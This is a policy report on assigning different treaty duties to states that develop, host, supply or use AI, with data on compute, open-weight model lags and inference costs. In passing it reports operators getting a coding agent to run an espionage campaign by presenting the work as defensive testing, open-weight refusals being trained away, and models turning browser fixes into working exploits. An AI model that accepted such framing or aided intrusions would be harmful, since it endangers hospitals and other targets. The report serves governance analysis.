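# Separate treaty duties for states that develop AI and states that deploy it

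## What it means to sort states by their role in AI

The use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model often involves several countries. Suppose that a company in state A trains a model, runs it in a data center in state B, and sells access to it. Someone in state C uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital in state D. Each of the four governments could have acted at a different point. A could have set conditions on how the company built the model. B could have required the data center's owner to identify its customers. C could have policed its own resident. D could have protected its hospital better, but it had no control over the company, the data center, or the attacker.

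An international agreement on AI would have to settle each state's duties. Environmental treaties have often divided states by wealth, giving poorer ones lighter or later duties. Role-based differentiation would instead give states different duties according to what they do with AI.

State A is an AI-developing state, where companies or agencies train the most capable models. (The prefix distinguishes it from a "developing country", which in diplomacy means a poorer one.) A is also a supplier state because foreign users get the model from there; a state that sells AI chips abroad is a supplier too. B is a host state because it has large AI data centers on its territory, whoever owns or uses them. C is an AI-deploying state, whose people, firms and agencies use advanced models trained abroad. D can suffer the harm without having any role in AI.

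One state can hold several of these roles. In September 2025, for example, the American developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied largely on Anthropic's own coding agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recount that the operators left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the agent and targeted roughly thirty organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The United States was therefore both the AI-developing state and the supplier state, and China, on that attribution, was the deploying state. But Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba also release advanced models abroad, so in other cases China is the developing and supplier state.

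### Training, inference and the frontier

One state can develop a model and another can deploy it, because building a model and running it are separate jobs. To build a model, the developer trains it by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time a user asks a question. Training produces a very large file, which can be moved to any place that has the chips to run it.

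A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that such systems could have dangerous capabilities, which is why negotiators would single them out. "Highest capability" is hard to write into law, so some lawmakers use a FLOP threshold, a cutoff based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets the cutoff at 10^26 operations.

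*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which places host a frontier developer. France and Canada are its boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their computation below the threshold. If the threshold were lower, both countries might become AI-developing states with no change in what anyone there is doing. Any treaty that sorts states by role will have this problem for some states.

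### Services and downloaded weights

Foreign users get a model in one of two main forms, and the form decides who controls it afterwards.

With a service, the weights stay on machines that the supplier controls. Users send requests and get answers, so the supplier can monitor what they do, refuse some of them, and withdraw the model. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the operators were using its product. Its control was still incomplete, because the operators got their requests through by presenting the work as defensive security testing, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

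The supplier's government can use these controls too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy.

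Countries that import a model also import its builder's judgments. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Someone has to decide whether missing a sick patient is worse than wrongly flagging a healthy one, and for an imported model that person usually works abroad.

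The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer cannot see or refuse requests made to the downloaded copies, and cannot recall them. Whoever runs the model controls it and can also retrain it, for example to serve a language the developer neglected or to remove its refusals. Anthony and colleagues consider openness a partial remedy for dependence on a few foreign companies, because it lowers the cost of entry for smaller players and makes it harder for a vendor to lock a country in.

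How much the loss of control matters depends on how capable the open models are. Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability the same month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed a full intrusion into a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours, once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A company selling access to a model could at least notice a customer who tried this every day. If the customer ran a downloaded copy instead, nobody else could notice except perhaps the owner of the machines.

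The owner of the machines is a significant exception, because most people who want to run a model as large as K3 will need space in somebody's data center. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. The state that hosts the data center therefore has a role again, though not for smaller models that fit on a desktop machine.

A duty to monitor users suits a state whose companies sell a service, but it makes no sense for a state whose companies have published the weights. Once the weights are public, the duty has to apply earlier, as a condition on training or release, or later, in the states where people run the copies. Schwab and colleagues make a related point about AI-generated sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce such images, but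 people may generate them wherever the model is available.

### Dividing states by wealth

Income-based differentiation gives states different duties according to wealth or developing-country status. The ozone treaty, for example, gave poorer countries a grace period. The best-known statement of the underlying idea is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts, depending on how much they contributed to the problem and how much they can do about it.

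The standard source for CBDR is the United Nations climate convention of 1992. Article 3 names the principle and concludes that "the developed country Parties should take the lead" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). The reason, given in the preamble, is that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions (United Nations, 1992). Under Article 4, reproduced by Security Council Report, every party must publish an inventory of its emissions, but only developed countries and others listed in an annex commit themselves to limiting theirs. The developed countries on a second list also pay towards the costs of the developing ones. Governments of poorer countries have fought to keep the principle. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023) credits India's insistence, supported by other countries of the Global South, for much of the form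 it took in the Paris Agreement.

Similar thinking has entered AI diplomacy. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global center for AI capacity and technology transfer, which could be modelled on the UN's climate technology center. ICT4Peace (2026) treats the AI divide as a development question and wants aid donors to regard computing power as infrastructure. One aim of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) is equality among all countries in both developing and applying AI. These ideas mainly concern what poorer states should receive and offer much less guidance on which states should hold back.

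### Dividing states by role

The rival proposal sorts states by their role in AI instead of by income. The few states where developers train frontier models would accept limits on development. All states, including those few, would have duties concerning misuse, hosting and data centers, since the few also have data centers and criminals who might misuse AI.

CBDR partly supports sorting states by their role in AI. One of its two grounds is contribution to the problem, and if frontier models are the source of the danger, training one is a contribution. Wealth was a reasonable proxy for contribution in 1992, because rich countries had burned most of the fuel, but it is a poor proxy for AI. China trains frontier models but is not on the climate convention's list of states with emission limits. Japan and Norway are on that list, but in Woodward and Rogoyski's terms they are "dependent" states,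 as are all states other than the two "producers". Schwab and colleagues faced the same difficulty when choosing their sample. They selected states by their position in the AI economy, because a definition based on economic advancement would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the sample.

The two methods also differ in how a state changes group. Under Article 4 of the climate convention, a party can be added to the list of states with emission limits only if it approves. A duty tied to an activity would not need the state's approval, because the limits would apply as soon as its companies began training above the threshold and would end if they stopped. Latecomers may not accept limits that the first movers never faced at the same stage.

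### The duties at issue

Treaties bind states, but companies and individuals carry out most of the acts in the chain. A duty on an AI-developing state therefore amounts, most of the time, to a duty to pass a law for its developers and enforce it. Lawyers already separate the firms. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) distinguishes developers, who invest in a general-purpose product, from deployers, who apply it to a specific use, and the EU's AI law has a comparable pair in "providers" and "deployers". Role-based differentiation carries that distinction up to governments. The duties under discussion are these:

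- Training limits, for AI-developing states. In a draft treaty article on AI training, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, one line falls at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's figure. Exceptions might allow larger runs, with an international agency overseeing them.
- Model security, also for AI-developing states, so that thieves cannot turn a closed model into an open one. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared existing frontier AI frameworks and found that nearly all require security measures such as protecting the weights against unauthorized access.
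- Incident notice. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as CSIS notes. In a treaty, governments would also have to warn each other, so that state D might hear from state A before the attack reached its hospital.
- Misuse policing, for AI-deploying states. State C would have to investigate and prosecute the person who attacked the hospital, even though the model came from abroad and the victims are foreigners.
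- Data-center registration, for host states. State B would keep a list of its large AI facilities and what they are for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes a step further in its plan for domestic regulation, with usage reports and audits of data centers.
- Customer checks, for host and supplier states. Companies that rent out AI chips or sell access to models would have to verify who the customer is and where. Anthropic's trouble in June 2026 suggests that this is not yet routine even at a leading developer.

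### Agreements already in force

No AI treaty in force divides states this way. The nearest candidate is the AI convention that the Council of Europe, the human rights organization in Strasbourg, opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan, the United States and many European states have signed it, but it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council.

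Entry into force would not create classes of states either. The convention places its duties on "each Party" alike (Council of Europe, 2024). It does call for "graduated and differentiated" measures, but the differences depend on how severe and how probable a harm is. The convention also leaves out most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it excludes much of the activity that a role-based treaty would limit first. The other international texts are weaker still, since the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 are not treaties, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies.

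National laws have moved partway towards dividing duties by role, without any agreement to do so. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, none of which has a frontier developer. The duties there fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. These governments cannot license or tax the companies that build frontier models, so they regulate those they can reach. Even this regulation is light, since only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

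## Arguments from fairness, capacity and incentives

A treaty that gives states unequal duties needs a justification for the inequality. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the available justifications in work on environmental damage, where the different justifications tend to support heavier duties for the same countries. For AI, each supports heavier duties for a different set of countries.

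### Four grounds for unequal duties

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue applies to states the rule parents teach children, that they should clean up their own mess. He argues that a party which has gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent should later carry extra burdens at least as large as its unfair advantage. Shue thinks it would be wrong to punish factory owners who could not have known what their carbon dioxide would do, but fair to hold them responsible for the damage. The same reasoning would make an AI developer responsible for damage from capabilities it could not have foreseen, without justifying punishment.

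Contribution to the problem is therefore a reason to sort states by role, but there are two complications. Shue's principle applies to harm already done, whereas the worst harms a frontier treaty would guard against have not happened. A limit on training is closer to what Shue calls a weaker rule, the polluter pays principle, under which producers bear the future costs of their pollution. Developers are also not the only contributors. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital contributes too, so the attacker's home state cannot claim that all the risk came from abroad.

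The ability-to-pay principle assigns burdens by income. Shue imagines three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, the poorest of whom needs $750 to survive. If each gives a third to a common project, the poorest is left with $600, which is too little to survive. Shue concludes that those with more should normally contribute at a higher rate. This argument concerns who should fund a common effort and has no bearing on who should stop training models.

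Duties are harder to assign by benefit received. Rich countries have argued that poor ones also gained from industrialization, through medicines and technology. Shue replies that poor countries paid for most of what they got, often with borrowed money. His reply works for AI services sold by subscription, but less well for open-weight models, which a clinic in a poor country can download for free. Judged by benefit, deploying states should bear some of the burden, though less than the states whose companies collect the profits.

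The need to develop also favors assigning duties by income. Shue holds that people without the essentials of a decent life may have to cooperate, but "should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation". Asking them to pay would take resources they need for those essentials. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) connects this concern to the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 and whose legal standing remains contested. It also describes an approach that ties a state's duties to its capabilities. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) goes further and treats closing the AI divide as a duty of cooperation under the UN covenant on economic and social rights, rather than as charity.

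For ozone and climate, Shue concluded that contribution to the problem, ability to pay and a guaranteed minimum all assign the initial costs to the wealthy industrial states. For AI, these grounds do not all assign the costs to the same states, because a state's wealth is a poor guide to whether frontier models are trained there.

International law also allows more than one ground for differentiated duties. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) examines the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025, which based these duties on states' historical and current emissions and their present capabilities. The climate treaties had avoided linking duties to historical emissions. The Court did not expressly accept vulnerability to harm, which would matter to a state like D in the hospital example, as a further basis. It also said that CBDR creates no new obligations and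 only helps to interpret treaties and customary law on the environment, so civil society groups that want CBDR in an AI treaty will have to get states to agree to it in negotiations.

### How the contributions of states add up

A fair division of duties can still fail to produce safety. Protection from dangerous AI resembles what economists call a public good: nobody can be shut out of it, and one country's enjoyment leaves as much for everyone else. Each country is therefore tempted to let others provide it. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), separates such goods by how the contributions combine. Write *q* for one state's contribution and *Q* for the protection that everyone gets:

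- Total effort: *Q* is the sum of all the *q*s. A ton of carbon dioxide avoided in any country counts the same.
- Weakest link: *Q* is the smallest *q*. Smallpox was not eradicated until the last infected country was free of it.
- Single best effort: *Q* is the largest *q*. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American use, and the whole world then had them.

Many people assume that AI belongs in the weakest-link group. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* opens with a warning by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. For a role-based treaty, this would mean that training limits depend on the least careful of the few states able to train frontier models, while misuse control depends on the least careful of all states.

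The claim about training is right for some dangers. If a single model could escape human control, or if a developer published the weights of a model that can design a pathogen, restraint everywhere else would not undo the harm. But the incentives for providing a weakest-link good can differ. Barrett points out that eradicating a disease is easy to agree on if the last infected country gains by finishing the job. If that country would still rather not act, the states face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each prefers not to comply even when all the others do. Training limits look more like the second case, because the commercial and military reward for training a stronger model is greatest when all rivals have stopped. Aid does not reduce that temptation, so the few states that develop AI need a way to verify each other's compliance and penalize cheating.

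The claim is only partly right about misuse. Ordinary fraud and hacking are total-effort problems. If nine states in ten police them well, there will be less of both, even though some criminals will move to the tenth. Misuse becomes a weakest-link problem when one success would be a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic. Barrett puts defense against bioterrorism in this group and expects states to underinvest in prevention and prefer to stockpile vaccines, because each state gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot rely on the others.

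Some safety work needs only one capable state. A tool that finds and repairs software flaws protects hospitals everywhere once its maker shares it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, think great powers may supply some safety this way out of self-interest, but warn that uncoordinated moves can also contribute to a race.

### Why help can work better than exemption

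Where misuse control does depend on the weakest link, exempting poor states defeats the purpose. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, prove a general result about this. Each state *i* in their model gets a benefit from the common level of protection and pays for its own contribution:

*V*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ(*Q*) − *C*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ), where *Q* is the smallest *q*.

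If all states are alike, they need no agreement, because they all want the same level. If they differ, an agreement could make them better off as a group, but it fails unless some states pay others. With well-designed payments, even an agreement among all states can hold.

Suppose a rich state and a poor state each choose a contribution *q*, which costs them *q*²/2, and *Q* is the lower of the two contributions. Each unit of *Q* is worth 10 to the rich state and 2 to the poor one, which has more urgent problems. Left alone, the poor state chooses 2, and the rich state gains nothing by going higher. The rich state ends up with 18 and the poor state with 2. The best joint level is 6, which would give the rich state 42 but leave the poor state at −6, so the poor state refuses. If the rich state pays the poor one between 8 and 24 to contribute 6, both are better off than they were at 2. If the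 treaty instead exempts the poor state and it contributes nothing, *Q* falls to zero and both lose.

Smallpox eradication is the relevant precedent for a treaty that depends on international assistance. It saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, including about $350 million for industrial countries, and international assistance totaled roughly $100 million. Yet Barrett records that the countries where smallpox persisted still paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, that voluntary contributions from others were miserly, and that the program nearly failed. A treaty that depends on assistance should therefore make contributions compulsory.

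Funding helps when a state wants to police misuse but lacks investigators. It doesn't help when a government shelters hackers because they attack its rivals, since that government already has the means to police them and payment would reward it for sheltering them.

### Income against role

The grid below places some real states by World Bank income group, as of 2025, and by their main role in AI.

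| | Trains frontier models | Hosts large AI data centers or trains smaller models | Mainly uses imported models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | United States | United Arab Emirates, Singapore | Estonia |
| Middle income | China | India, Malaysia | Ghana |
| Low income | None | None | Malawi |

Assigning duties by income gives the same result as assigning them by role for rich states that develop AI and poor states that only deploy it, but not for rich deployers or poorer developers. The United States is rich and trains frontier models, so it owes the most on either basis, and Malawi owes the least.

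A treaty that assigned duties by developing-country status would give China lighter or later duties, while one that assigned them by role would limit China's AI training from the first day. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are rich, but neither is on the climate convention's list of states with emission limits, and *Can apparent bystanders* counts Singapore in the Global South. Rajamani explains that states joined the climate lists by identifying themselves, without fixed criteria. A role-based treaty would ignore developing-country status and require the Emirates and Singapore to register their data centers and check the centers' customers.

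India has a low average income and a substantial technical base. By 2023 it had built 18 supercomputers under a national program, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. An income-based treaty might let India wait a long time before registering facilities like these, whereas a role-based treaty would require it to register them at once.

Assigning duties by role alone makes less sense for Estonia. As a user of imported models, it would have the same misuse duties as Malawi, although it has far more money and police expertise to meet them.

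The duties discussed so far also leave out the work of rating a model's answers during training. *Can apparent bystanders* identifies countries whose workers do this rating as another place where governments could have influence.

### Three incentive problems

Duties based on a state's role are easier to evade than duties based on its wealth, because a state can give up a role much more easily than it can become poor. A developer might move its training to a country outside the treaty, or a government might hide a military training run. Barrett describes the same leakage with pollution, where a cut by one group of countries shifts dirty industry to others. Placing duties at several points in the supply chain would partly address the problem. If training moves from state A to state B, B still has duties as a host, and the state that supplied the chips still has its own, provided that both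 have joined the treaty.

Trade penalties are the usual response to states that stay out of a treaty. *Why Cooperate?*, Jonathan Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's later book of the same title, contrasts the ozone treaty, which threatened outsiders with trade sanctions, with the Kyoto climate protocol, which limited emissions only in the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly adds that replacing ozone-destroying chemicals was cheap and replacing fossil fuels was not. The cost of giving up frontier training is probably closer to that of replacing fossil fuels.

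The AI-developing states may struggle to threaten each other with credible penalties. For Barrett, a threat must be both severe and credible, which is easiest between two parties. The United States and China could each threaten to resume training if the other cheated. That threat is credible from a government that mainly fears falling behind, but much less so from one that believes the next model could be a catastrophe for everyone, including itself.

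Roles can also change within a year, far faster than countries have moved between income groups. The Court's climate opinion gives some support for adjusting duties as roles change, since it held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". The Court also described a spectrum of states, and Judge Xue objected that this left the 110 or so developing countries in the middle without specific criteria for their position. A computing threshold is at least specific, but to be useful it has to apply before a training run starts, so states approaching it would need to give notice of planned runs. Some duties should continue after a state leaves a role. If its companies have published dangerous model weights and then stop training, the copies remain in use, and on Shue's principle the state still has a duty to remedy the harm they cause.

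Deploying states may complain that they are paying to contain risks they did not create. For the poorest of them, Shue's argument about the roof is enough to reject any demand that they pay. It does not excuse them from acting once someone else covers the cost, and they are partly responsible for their own residents' crimes in any case. Blomquist and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that talk of shared responsibility will make the leading developers and their governments less accountable.

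### Letting role set the duty and income set the help

Together, these arguments suggest that a state's role should determine what it must do, and its income should determine how much help it gets and how soon it must comply. Shue's principles fit together in roughly the same way. Contribution determines who has to change their behavior, ability to pay determines who funds the effort, and the guaranteed minimum protects those who cannot afford to take part.

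The rule should allow extra time in fewer cases. A grace period does limited damage when the problem depends on total effort, because states that comply early still reduce the harm. Where one failure is enough to cause the harm, a ten-year delay for some states leaves every state exposed for ten years, so those states must get funding instead of extra time. No state should get a grace period on training limits, since a state that can afford a frontier training run does not need relief on grounds of poverty.

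Under this version, China would accept training limits immediately, and the Emirates would meet a host state's duties at their own expense. India would register its large facilities now, with aid where policing is expensive. Estonia and Malawi would have the same misuse laws, but Estonia would pay for its own enforcement and contribute to Malawi's.

States would still dispute who should pay and what form the help should take. Charging states by their contribution to the problem would put the burden on those that train frontier models, perhaps through a levy on their developers, while charging by ability to pay would also include rich states that train none. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures require or advance powerful capabilities, so a donor might spread the capabilities it wants to contain. That risk is small when the help is training for investigators but large when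 it is access to the strongest hacking models.

Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests of a just arrangement: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer states build their own capacity. The combined rule deals with costs and, if the help is good, capacity. It gives Malawi no share in the profits from AI and no vote on where the training threshold is set. Malawi's government could reasonably ask for both before it signs.

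## Measurements of where models are trained, hosted and used

A treaty that limits training in a few AI-developing states is based on the assumption that there are only a few and that the list will not change much. The best-known count of models by country is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The Next Web (2026) reports the investment figures from the same review. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI also adds up the performance of the large chip clusters it knows of. Researchers at Oxford mapped the hubs where cloud companies rent out AI chips, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the researchers' totals.

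| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The Next Web |
| Share of AI computing since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Share of known cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Public cloud hubs with AI chips, out of 132 | 26 | 22 | ITPro |

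The American lead over China ranges from 1.2:1 in cloud hubs to 23:1 in private investment. Most of the variation comes from what each count includes.

### Models, money and chips

Stanford HAI sorts notable models, a wider class than frontier models, by the national affiliation of the organizations that developed them. According to Fudan University, the American total was 61 in 2023 and 40 in 2024, while China's was 15 in both years and then doubled. South Korea came third in 2025 with five, though Woodward and Rogoyski class it as a dependent state. Weighting each model by its training computation reduces the influence of small models. Dror Poleg did this with Epoch AI's database of notable models, splitting joint projects equally between countries, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training computation.

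Private investment figures exaggerate the difference in AI ability between the United States and China. They leave out state money, which matters more in China. The Next Web notes that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points, despite the 23-fold difference in private investment.

The Oxford figures differ from Epoch AI's because they count every hub equally, whatever its size. By that method the European Union, with 27 hubs, is ahead of the United States, although Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of cluster performance in May 2025. The Oxford count also omits everything outside the public cloud. The AI Index figure of 5,427 American data centers, by contrast, must include thousands of ordinary facilities without AI chips. The chip and cluster shares are a better guide to who could train a frontier model.

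Epoch AI's two figures for China, 10 and 15 percent, differ in date and method. The chip estimate runs into 2026, so it includes more of the recent American building boom. The cluster figure depends on which sites are publicly known, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. By either figure, China is a distant second to the United States and well ahead of any other single country.

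China's own chips are unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Host states

Hosting is more widespread than frontier training. The Oxford researchers found AI chips in the public clouds of 33 countries, 24 with chips suited to training and nine with chips only for inference. (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the total as 32, but 24 and nine make 33.) Brazil was the only South American country among them, and South Africa was the only African one.

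These counts matter for a treaty because a state with AI computing on its territory is better placed to impose rules on AI systems than a state without it, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A duty to register large data centers would apply to dozens of states from the start, even if training limits applied to only two. The number of states with such a duty will probably grow. The forecasting project Europe 2031 expects in its *Compute Forecast* that Europe's AI data centers will go from about 2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, if builders complete most of the announced projects.

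### Who uses which models

Figures on use are weaker than figures on chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who shop around for models. Its figures leave out everyone who uses a chatbot through the supplier's own app or runs a downloaded copy.

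American companies dominate paid AI services. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Revenue understates the use of models that people can download for free, so this estimate is compatible with Chinese companies' dominance in open-weight models.

Mozilla also surveyed developers and found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Closed models were ahead only in Western Europe and South America, so the split does not follow wealth. Complaints about computing costs hardly follow wealth either, since 28 percent of South Asian developers and 26 percent of North American developers made them.

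Neither data set sorts users by national income, and the survey's regional results have no row for Africa. This is a serious gap for a treaty that would require Malawi to police misuse. Suppliers would be unable to see some of the use there anyway. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model small enough to run on their phones.

Few African firms could run a large model without renting chips abroad. The Decoder reports that American companies operate 87 of the Oxford hubs. An African company that chooses a Chinese model to avoid American ones may well end up running it in an American company's data center.

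### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Counting only to the date the weights were released, the lag was 64 days for Kimi and 175 for Ergo. Earlier releases were in the same range, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025.

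Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index, and its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

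All these figures use released models as the standard, but the leading companies have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of figures Anthropic published.

The most relevant lag for misuse is six or seven months. If a closed model gains a capability that endangers computer networks, governments have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

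### The moving frontier and a fixed capability

Building a model with a particular capability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, gets cheaper every year. Matching the best model of the day does not necessarily get cheaper, because the best models keep improving.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes *C* operations to train when it first appears, and better methods make training *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, a newcomer needs *C*/*g*ᵗ operations to match it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale, estimates *g* at about six. An older estimate of three used data that ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 by drawing a line through the models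 that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

The table applies these rates to a model that initially takes 10^26 operations to train. The last column assumes that each chip is an Nvidia H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The original training run would take 25,000 of these chips about four months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed two years later | Chips needed for a four-month run |
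|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI article gave a reason to distrust the rate behind it. The commenter objected that some models, such as Grok 3, were first to reach a capability level only because their developers made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computation, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. But even at the sixfold rate, a capability that once needed one of the world's larger clusters needs 700 chips after two years, if the newcomer knows the improved methods.

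The leading developers also know those methods, and they keep adding chips. If a leader doubles its computing each year while efficiency improves sixfold, its effective computing grows twelvefold. The effective computing of a rival with a constant number of chips grows only sixfold, so the rival falls further behind each year even as it keeps reaching milestones that others reached earlier.

This is why the frontier can stay in a few states while training gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* supports this point. It reports that the top companies do not yet use most of the world's AI computing, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding it faster than the world as a whole, and the leaders' share could become much larger within a few years.

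Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said outsiders often overestimate such figures. Databases built on outside estimates may therefore overstate the American share of training computation. According to the same article, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

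That would not make developing the most advanced models inexpensive. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data, as well as for the final training run. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that the same model would take 10^26 with methods developed since.

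The disclosure weakens the case for excluding France and Canada from the group of AI-developing states, because some frontier models now also fall below the threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to exclude the two countries. Negotiators would have to consider what the models can do, and any FLOP threshold would need regular revision.

### The price of running a model

Most people who misuse AI will never train a model, so the price of inference matters more to them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna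 matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Prices fall fastest when a score has just been reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is under fivefold a year. Prices may also have fallen faster than costs. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so users get the low prices only as long as investors keep paying.

Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If that price fell as fast as the benchmark prices, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within about a year, at which point a host state has no data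 center to inspect.

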